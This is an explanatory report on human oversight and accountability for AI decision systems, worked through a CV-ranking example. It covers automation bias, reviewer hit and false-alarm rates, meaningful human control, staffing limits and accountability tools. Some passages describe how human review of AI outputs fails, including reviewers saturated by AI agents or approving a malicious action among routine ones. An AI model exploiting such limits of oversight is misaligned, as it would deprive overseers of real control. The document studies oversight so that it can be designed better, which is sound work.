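An employer could fully automate the reading and scoring of CVs, have the tool recommend a shortlist that recruiters can alter, and leave recruiters to send every message. The recruiters would be in the loop only for the decision and the message. If the tool overlooked five years of experience in a CV, a recruiter who saw only the summary and the score would have no reason to object to the rejection. The recruiter would have to open the CV to catch the mistake.

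Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They advise designers to consider first how a given degree of automation would affect people's performance, including their workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. Loss of skill is a particular problem for oversight. A recruiter who checks shortlists for two years instead of reading applications may get worse at reading applications, which is the skill that checking requires.

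The model describes a design better than it predicts how people will perform with it. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Kaber argues that the results depend on more than how people process information. An employer can use the model's four stages to work out where a recruiter could step in, but has to test whether recruiters do so.

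### Meaningful human control

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but not on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being in the loop is not enough. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but lacks the information and options to control anything.

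Their definition builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to processes that include machines and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts changed. Tracking failed in an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, because researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a hiring tool might rank past applicants well because good ones happened to use a certain CV template,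 and its results would look fine until other people started using that template.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the tracking condition concerns whether a machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals. Engineers usually think of control differently, as a causal link between a controller and a machine. A recruiter can therefore have a working override button for a tool that fails the tracking condition.

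**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition isn't met because no single person understands both things. The same could happen if the hiring tool's engineers knew that it handled career gaps badly but left fairness to the employer, while the recruiters felt responsible for fairness but didn't know about the problem.

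On this account, a system can be under meaningful control without anyone approving each output. For example, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under control if planners gave it a separate lane. Control also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is culpable for that reason.

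The hardest question is whose reasons a system should track. In hiring, the employer wants to fill posts quickly, applicants want to be considered fairly, and the law forbids discrimination. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept also remains vague and contested in law. Meaningful human control helps in finding gaps in a design, but an auditor could hardly use it to pass or fail one.

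### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the individual overseer. They hold that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions are each necessary, and together sufficient, for an overseer to be effective.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button gives an overseer this power unless the button is broken or the organisation ignores whoever presses it. How much power is enough depends on the task. For a tool that recommends university applicants, the overseer may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. If a recruiter can move an applicant up the ranking only after the interview slots are full, the recruiter has no causal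 power that matters to the applicant.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what they would lead to. Gaube and colleagues point out that information has to be available, and that the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A warning about a bad transcript fails if it never reaches the recruiter's screen, if it arrives among fifty others, or if the recruiter thinks it is only about spelling. Seeing the tool's score first can also reduce epistemic access, because people then notice evidence that fits the score more than evidence against it.

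Overseers have self-control if they can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through. Tiredness or the job itself can take this away. For example, Sterz and colleagues note that monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Telling such an overseer to concentrate will not help much, so the employer has to change the job.

Finally, the overseer must want to reduce the risks. In an extreme case, a racist overseeing university admissions might override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Role conflicts are a more ordinary problem. A manager may be responsible both for inviting only the best candidates and for correcting unfair rankings, and the second duty may require inviting people who look less suitable. Employers can also accidentally discourage well-motivated overseers from intervening. If recruiters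 have to file a report every time they override the tool, some will let bad recommendations stand.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Conversely, an employer cannot make a powerless recruiter responsible by calling them an overseer. Overseers seem to sense this. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those with one.

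Better jobs may help motivate overseers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, recommends giving overseers a role they can identify with and a chance to master it. This may make good intentions more likely, though it will not stop someone who means to do harm.

The four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough. This is a weakness, because if a recruiter misses most bad rankings, one can always conclude afterwards that the recruiter did not know enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

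*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write, defend and test software, suggests measurements that would help with both approaches. In hiring, an employer could slip applications with known ranking errors into the queue and count how many the recruiters catch. It could also compare the time they spend on each application with the time a competent review takes. Finally, it could compare how often they override the tool with how often the tool is wrong, since a recruiter who never overrides a tool known to be wrong 5% of the time is not really reviewing its output.

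### Risk, reversibility and time

Organisations cannot closely oversee every system. Kandikatla and Radeljić match the type of oversight to the risk, with a person in the loop for medium and high risks and on the loop for low ones. The EU AI Act also ties oversight to risk, since its Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. But risk level alone is not enough to decide the type of oversight, because what a person can usefully do also depends on how much time they have and whether the outcome can be reversed.

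People can safely review a decision after it is made if mistakes are easy to reverse. An employer could, for example, hold every rejection for a week before sending it, so that recruiters on the loop have time to find and withdraw bad ones, though applicants would wait a little longer. When nobody can reverse a mistake, as with a surgical error, a person has to be able to stop it before it happens.

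Some decisions leave no time for human review. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe collision avoidance systems in aircraft, which pilots can override but normally obey in split-second emergencies. Pilots exercise control mostly before the flight, by checking that the equipment will let them do their job or relying on others to check it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* has a similar rule for software. If a decision is needed faster than a competent reviewer could make it, the system should act within limits that people set in advance instead of waiting for approval. Systems of many AI agents make this problem worse. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

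Hiring is different because a few days' delay rarely matters. The recruiters can take their time over any one case, but they don't have enough working hours to do so for every case.

### When two recruiters are not enough

If a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing 10,000 applications a month takes 500 hours. The two recruiters nominally have 320 hours a month between them, and perhaps 300 after meetings and holidays. In 300 hours, they can review 6,000 applications properly, or all 10,000 at 1.8 minutes each.

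The employer could instead have recruiters review a sample, use alerts to direct them to likely mistakes, hire more recruiters or automate less. The tool ranks 270 good applicants too low each month, and one way to compare these options is to count how many of those applicants a recruiter would find. The figures below rest on invented assumptions and describe the best case, in which a recruiter recognises every good applicant whose application they read. The figures include the time to read every application the tool ranks near the top, normally 1,000.

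| Choice | Recruiter hours a month | Good applicants found, out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of low-ranked applications | 300 | 150 |
| Alerts that flag likely mistakes | 106 | 243 |
| More recruiters, who read everything | 500 | 270 |
| No tool for management jobs | 300 | 240 |

After spending 50 hours on the top-ranked applications, the recruiters can read a sample of 5,000 from the other 9,000. They still miss 120 good applicants because nobody opens their applications. Sampling is much better for measuring the tool's error rate than for finding individual applicants it wrongly ranked low. Reading a random 500 applications to measure that rate would take only 25 hours.

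**Alerts.** The table assumes software that flags 90% of the wrongly low-ranked applicants and 10% of the correctly ranked applicants. It would produce 243 correct alerts and 873 false alarms, or more than three false alarms for every correct alert. Reviewing them all would take about 56 hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when most cases are harmless.

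A good alert is also hard to build, because a provider that could reliably tell which rankings were wrong could correct them instead. Alerts are more plausible when they detect conditions in which the tool is known to perform poorly, such as a bad transcript or a foreign qualification. Sterz and colleagues also describe a statistical method, conformal prediction, in which a system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. The method made decisions more accurate on certain tasks.

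In a simulation with AI agents, *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch* (2026) compared reviewing cases in order of arrival with reviewing the riskiest first. With the same capacity, the risk-based order raised coverage from 65.6% to 91.7%. The share of biased decisions caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the study, a system with many unreviewed cases can look from outside like one that works. An employer that uses alerts should therefore record which applications a person read, and use some of the time saved to review a random sample of unflagged applications.

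**More staff.** The employer would need four recruiters instead of two, at about 150 hours each. In theory, reading every application finds the most good applicants, but only about one low-ranked application in 33 would contain a mistake, so the work would be monotonous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models people approving the actions of AI coding agents, treats attention as limited. In its example, a reviewer who has approved hundreds of routine actions approves a malicious one, while a reviewer who gets only five requests reads each carefully. This result comes from a model, not an experiment with people, but it gives a reason to doubt that four recruiters would find all 270.

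**Less automation.** Suppose half of the applications are for management jobs, and the tool makes seven-eighths of its mistakes on them. If the employer stops using the tool for those jobs, the recruiters spend 250 hours reading 5,000 management applications and 50 hours checking the tool's work on the rest. They find about 240 of the good applicants. But judging an application without a ranking may take longer than checking the tool's ranking. At five minutes each, the management applications alone would take 417 hours. The employer should also test whether recruiters judge management applications better than the tool does.

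On these figures, alerts backed by a random sample look best, provided the employer can find an alert that works nearly as well as the one in the table. If it cannot, but knows where the tool is weak, it can achieve almost as much with its existing staff by using the tool for fewer jobs.

Monthly averages can also hide overload. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculated how many events would need human review in several fraud datasets. In one, 46% of events needed review on average, but the share exceeded 50% in 40.8% of the observations. A team able to review half of all events would have seemed large enough but would often have fallen behind. If the hiring tool received 15,000 applications one January, full review would take 750 hours.

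Recruiters who fall behind can hurry or let applications wait. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recommends a fixed limit on total review hours, so that a surge in submissions lengthens the queue but does not shorten each review. The limit applies to hours, not cases, because some cases take longer than expected. It protects review quality but does not reduce the shortfall. With 300 hours and no other change, 4,000 applications would join the queue every month, and many applicants would take another job before anyone read their applications.

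## How well human overseers catch errors

The comparison of staffing options assumed that a recruiter recognises every good applicant whose application they read. Real overseers miss some errors and object to some acceptable outputs, so a measure of oversight has to count both kinds of mistake.

### Hits and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight as signal detection, the task of picking out a signal, here a wrong or unfair output, from noise. An overseer's **hit rate** is the share of wrong outputs they object to, and their **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound outputs they object to. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as gathering evidence that something is wrong until they have enough to justify stepping in, an amount called their **threshold**.

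Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong. An overseer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs.

| | Overseer objects | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong outputs** | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| **Sound outputs** | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Only 120 of the 610 objections, about one in five, are right. The rest are false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%, because there are 49 sound outputs for every wrong one. If 20% of the outputs were wrong, three in four of the same overseer's objections would be right. As a system improves, its overseer's objections therefore become less likely to be right, even if the overseer is as good as before.

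The rate at which an overseer agrees with a system is a poor measure of how well the overseer catches errors. The overseer in the table accepts about 94% of outputs. Someone who objected to 610 outputs at random would accept just as many but catch only about 12 errors. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The auditors found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. Whether the officers deferred too much depends on how often VioGén was wrong and which recommendations they rejected.

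### Where to set the threshold

An overseer can catch more errors by objecting on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms. Alternatively, the overseer can get better at telling wrong outputs from sound ones, through skill or better information. Signal detection theory measures this ability as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For the overseer above, d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9, compared with 0 for someone who objects at random.

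The next table keeps d′ at 1.9 and changes only the threshold. It assumes that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for wrong and sound outputs.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Needless objections | Share of objections that are right | Wrong results if every objection reverses the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 27 | 13 | 67% | 186 |
| High | 80 | 154 | 34% | 274 |
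| As in the example | 120 | 490 | 20% | 570 |
| Low | 160 | 1,424 | 10% | 1,464 |

Without an overseer, 200 results would be wrong. The overseer in the example would leave 570 wrong if every objection reversed the output. Even the very high threshold, which gives the fewest wrong results possible at this level of skill, prevents only 14.

Oversight can still be worthwhile, because a missed error and a needless objection are rarely equally harmful. The overseer makes about four needless objections for each error caught, so the objections do more good than harm if a missed error is more than about four times as bad as a needless objection. In hiring, an objection could trigger a second reading. At three minutes each, 610 second readings take about 30 hours. With the low threshold, the overseer would flag 40 more errors, but the second readings would take about 49 more hours.

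Employers also influence, sometimes by accident, how much evidence overseers need before they object to an AI output. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. A recruiter with such a target will need stronger evidence before objecting to a ranking, however good they are at spotting bad ones.

### Following wrong outputs and missing unflagged ones

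Automation bias takes two forms, which researchers call errors of commission and errors of omission. A recruiter makes an error of commission by rejecting a good applicant because a hiring tool ranked them low, and an error of omission by not checking a garbled interview transcript because no warning appeared.

Errors of commission affect experts too. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment, published in the journal *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their choices got worse when they saw wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations.

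These experiments do not show whether people defer to AI in particular or to any earlier judgement. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a piece of student work graded 5 out of 10 and decided what grade it deserved. The 5 was always wrong, because the work merited either 8 or 2. The materials marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system.

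When the grade was too low, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. The difference was 0.3 points, or 22%, in the researchers' regression, but only about 14% in the raw averages. When the grade was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference.

Most of the shortfall therefore had nothing to do with AI, because teachers removed only about half of a colleague's three-point error. But the AI label made them less likely to correct errors that hurt the student. The hiring tool makes the same kind of error when it ranks a good applicant too low. The experiment used a single imaginary case, with a €0.50 donation to charity as the reward, so teachers may take more care with their own students. Because every grade was wrong, the experiment could not measure how often teachers would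 change a correct one.

Errors of omission are harder to study, because researchers have to watch people for long periods when little happens. In the older complacency experiment described earlier, even the better group missed nearly half of the automation's failures. The EDPS notes that vigilance declines when failures are rare, so a more reliable system may have a less attentive overseer. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show.

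### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

Overseers can also fail without trusting the system too much. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to test whether professionals would correct discriminatory recommendations (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

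First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times, based on each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and those in banking earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

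The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One had no AI. Another had a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The third had a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
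|---|---|---|---|
| Sums done by the people hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums, had participants followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Repayment on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repayment, had participants followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Participants largely ignored the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

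The advice still affected who was chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias, while the generic AI shifted choices towards men and Germans. Both accounts of the experiment report the shift towards men, but they describe it differently. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, says that the generic AI led to discrimination against women. One passage of the full report says instead that it reduced discrimination against men, and reports a reversal among male participants.

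Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. In signal detection terms, participants had a low threshold for rejecting advice but little ability to tell good advice from bad, so making them more sceptical would not have helped.

The experiment has limits. Participants chose no better than chance without AI, probably because recruitment experience does not help predict who will be quick at sums. The AI's advantage may also be overstated, since the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test the AI on. But the 13 participants in follow-up interviews and workshops raised a problem that would exist in a real office. They put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

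An experiment at the University of Washington, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, found that people followed biased advice more readily. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices showed the same bias as the recommendations. The two experiments differ on how much people follow advice, but people did not reliably filter out the discrimination in either one.

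### Asking for a second independent opinion

Overseers might do better if they never saw the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person, who also works without the AI's advice, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 human judgements from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes.

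The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But it was worse at catching the AI's errors:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | AI advice | Separate judgements with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The 80% is less impressive than it looks because people who received advice also rejected 66% of the right answers they disagreed with. They mostly stuck to their first judgement. Tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend, but they often made the same mistakes as the AI, presumably because some cases are hard for both.

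Since the AI was right 77% of the time, the procedure gained more from accepting its right answers than it lost from accepting its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. An organisation that wants the highest average accuracy should consider the procedure, but one that mainly wants protection against the AI's errors may prefer another design. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody reviews the case. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker, which would add 110 to 245 hours of work for 10,000 job applications at three minutes each.

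### Twelve mistaken assumptions

People in experiments are usually free to reject a system's output, but at work they may lack the authority, time or motivation to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists 12 common assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken, and gives an example of each.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
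| The system will hand difficult cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Wrong suggestions made the 27 radiologists less accurate |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's predictions of reoffending |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
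| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automated flight-control system |
| Overseers have suitable means to override the system | Some managers of Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice misled the 220 clinicians |
| Oversight makes up for a system's flaws | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
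| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in a tool that predicts partner violence |
| Overseers are able to do the task | Uber's safety driver was not watching the road |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Australian officials had targets for issuing welfare debt notices under the Robodebt scheme |

The EDPS chose examples that went wrong, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. The meta-analysis of human-AI performance described earlier is a stronger reason to doubt that people and machines work better together.

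The examples from Britain's exams, Poland and Australia suggest that the share of errors overseers catch in an experiment can overstate how well they protect people in practice. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, and EDPS considers that they had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override them. Many processed the notices without a proper review because managers put volume ahead of accuracy. Training staff to recognise wrong notices would have achieved little unless their targets had also changed.

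### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Legal scholars and computer scientists have asked whether lawmakers should rely on human oversight at all. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the best-known critique, reviews such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. It argues that the policies also do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend an inaccurate or discriminatory system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The public then feels safer than it is, and the agency and its supplier have less reason to fix the system.

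EDPS cites Green and takes a similar view. It warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its errors. Oversight can also come too late. If police arrest someone because a system misidentified them, releasing them after a human check does not undo the arrest.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas an ordinary oversight rule lets it assume that its staff will catch the algorithm's errors.

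The experiments support Green's first claim better than his second. They show that people often fail to correct algorithms, but they do not test whether oversight rules lead organisations to adopt worse ones. Cases such as Watson for Oncology make that effect plausible, though without the rules some organisations might have used the same systems with no human check. Institutional review can keep a bad hiring tool out of use, but individual oversight is still needed to help applicants whom a generally good tool ranks wrongly. Green also writes about governments, whereas a private employer has no obvious public body to approve its choice of software.

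### Can better design, training and selection make oversight work?

Defenders of oversight reply that these failures reflect how organisations set it up. Sterz and colleagues point to research in which operators identified errors in automated systems. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine mention child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and drivers who intervened when their autonomous cars were getting into danger. These cases disprove the strongest version of the critique, that people cannot oversee algorithms at all, but they do not establish that a particular organisation's oversight works.

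Some evidence supports training overseers. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned about errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the others. This does not show that the warned participants caught most errors, and the two groups' estimates of the error rate did not differ significantly. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training and confidence scores as inconsistent.

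**Design** can give overseers practice and feedback. Airport security uses software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This addresses errors of omission because screeners encounter threats more often. Planting wrongly ranked applications in the queue, suggested earlier as a way to measure oversight, would give recruiters the same practice.

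**Selection** has the clearest numbers. Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. For people in the weakest group, separate judgements with a tiebreaker from the strongest group were 17 points more accurate than giving them AI advice. With a weak tiebreaker, separate judgements were 1 point less accurate. An employer could therefore reserve its best recruiters for disputed applications. However, this result concerns overall accuracy, and Riedl and Weidmann's data suggested that skill at the task may matter less when people can question the AI.

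Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that organisations should use human overseers only in cases where they have proved effective. An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for the EU to make tests of their effectiveness mandatory. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, explains that checklists are simple but may not reveal whether oversight works, while experiments take a lot of resources.

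In the worked example, a tester needs about 92 wrong outputs to estimate a hit rate of around 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If 2% of outputs are wrong, finding that many means establishing the right answer for about 4,600 outputs. Planting 92 known errors among ordinary applications would take much less work, but it would overstate the hit rate if the planted errors were easier to spot than the tool's own.

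## Accountability: who must answer for an AI system's effects

Suppose the employer plants known errors among its applications and finds that the recruiters miss half of them. Applicants benefit from the test only if the employer acts on the result. It is more likely to act if someone else can ask what it did and penalise a bad answer.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an **actor** has to explain and justify its conduct to a **forum**. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a rejected applicant sues the employer for discrimination, the employer is the actor and the court is the forum. The employer has to explain how it used the hiring tool, and the court can question its witnesses, rule against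 it and award damages. Bovens thinks answering to the public or to campaign groups may fall short of full accountability, because they often cannot impose sanctions.

Responsibility, liability and transparency each cover only part of accountability. A recruiter can be **responsible** for a bad rejection, morally or because checking it was their job, even if nobody ever asks them to explain it. **Liability** is legal exposure to damages or punishment, and a company can settle a claim without explaining anything. **Transparency** makes information available, but an employer can publish its tool's error rate without giving anyone a right to question it.

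Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is a standard of good conduct, from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. Under the OECD AI Principles, organisations should "be accountable", mostly in the first sense. The OECD's *Advancing Accountability in AI* (2023) makes the principle more practical by tying it to risk management. Organisations define a system's context and the people it affects, assess and treat the risks, and govern the process through monitoring, documentation and consultation. These steps prepare an organisation to explain itself, but it could take most of them without any outside forum that can demand an explanation.

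### Many hands, opaque systems and the responsibility gap

One firm may supply a hiring tool's training data, while the provider's engineers choose what the tool scores, the head of recruitment sets the cut-off and a recruiter approves the rejection. If a good applicant is rejected, each of them can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, when writing about public officials.

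An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants may be unable to explain a ranking, either because the provider keeps the model secret or because the model combines so many features that even its engineers cannot say why one applicant came out below another. A law or contract can require the provider to disclose the model, but disclosing a complex model does not make it understandable. A court or regulator can still ask questions that the employer should be able to answer, such as how it tested the tool and why it thought the error rate was acceptable.

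The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines may cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its makers and operators may be able to do neither.

One reply is that releasing an unpredictable system is itself a decision, and whoever made it can answer for it. Another is that the gap concerns blame, whereas a forum can demand an explanation and a remedy without blaming anyone. Illinois took roughly this second approach in a law that came into force in January 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that an employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The employer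 would be liable even if nobody intended or foresaw the result. This second reply works better for the law than for morality, since an employer can owe compensation for a harm that was nobody's fault.

### Moral crumple zones

Sometimes people are too quick to blame one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied accidents in which people blamed a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. She calls this a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

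A self-driving Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver was looking down towards her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to avoid erratic manoeuvres. It relied on the driver to step in but had not designed the system to alert her, according to the preliminary findings quoted in *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber’s Fatal Pedestrian Collision*.

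Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

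The case only partly fits Elish's idea. The driver could have braked, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber had given one person a monotonous monitoring job, which people do badly, and made her the last safeguard. The NTSB examined all of this but cannot punish anyone, and the driver was the only defendant in the criminal case.

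### Does naming a person make them more careful?

There is still a good argument for naming someone. Gaube and colleagues found that overseers who share a duty can each leave a problem to the other. A named recruiter has a reason to check, and to complain when there is too little time to do so.

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had people do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), found that accountability makes people think more carefully mainly when they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that is interested in how they decided and not known to favour a particular answer.

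So an employer that regularly asks recruiters to talk through a few decisions may get more careful work. It probably won't if it looks for someone to blame after a lawsuit, or if recruiters know that management wants the tool's rankings approved. Accountability also doesn't give recruiters more time, so a recruiter who is named as responsible but has under two minutes per application may feel more anxious without reading much more.

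### Eight tools, from role assignment to appeal

The table lists the tools organisations use to put accountability into practice, in roughly the order the employer and its provider would use them.

| Tool | Who answers to whom | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Role assignment | Named employees to their managers | Whether they have the time and power to do the job |
| Documentation | The provider to employers, auditors and regulators | How the tool performs on this employer's applicants |
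| Logs | Recruiters to the employer, and the employer to investigators | Why a recruiter accepted a ranking |
| Impact assessment | The project team to whoever approves the purchase | Harms that nobody thought of |
| Internal audit | The development team to senior management | Whether management will act on the findings |
| External audit | The audited company to clients, regulators or the public | Anything outside the auditor's brief or data |
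| Incident reports | The company to a regulator or the public | How common a harm is, since many cases go unreported |
| Appeal | The employer to an applicant | Errors that affect people who do not appeal |

Assigning roles can be as simple as listing who may switch the tool off and who investigates complaints. Under NIST's framework, organisations should document these roles. The list needs to include the provider, or the employer may find that nobody is obliged to fix the model.

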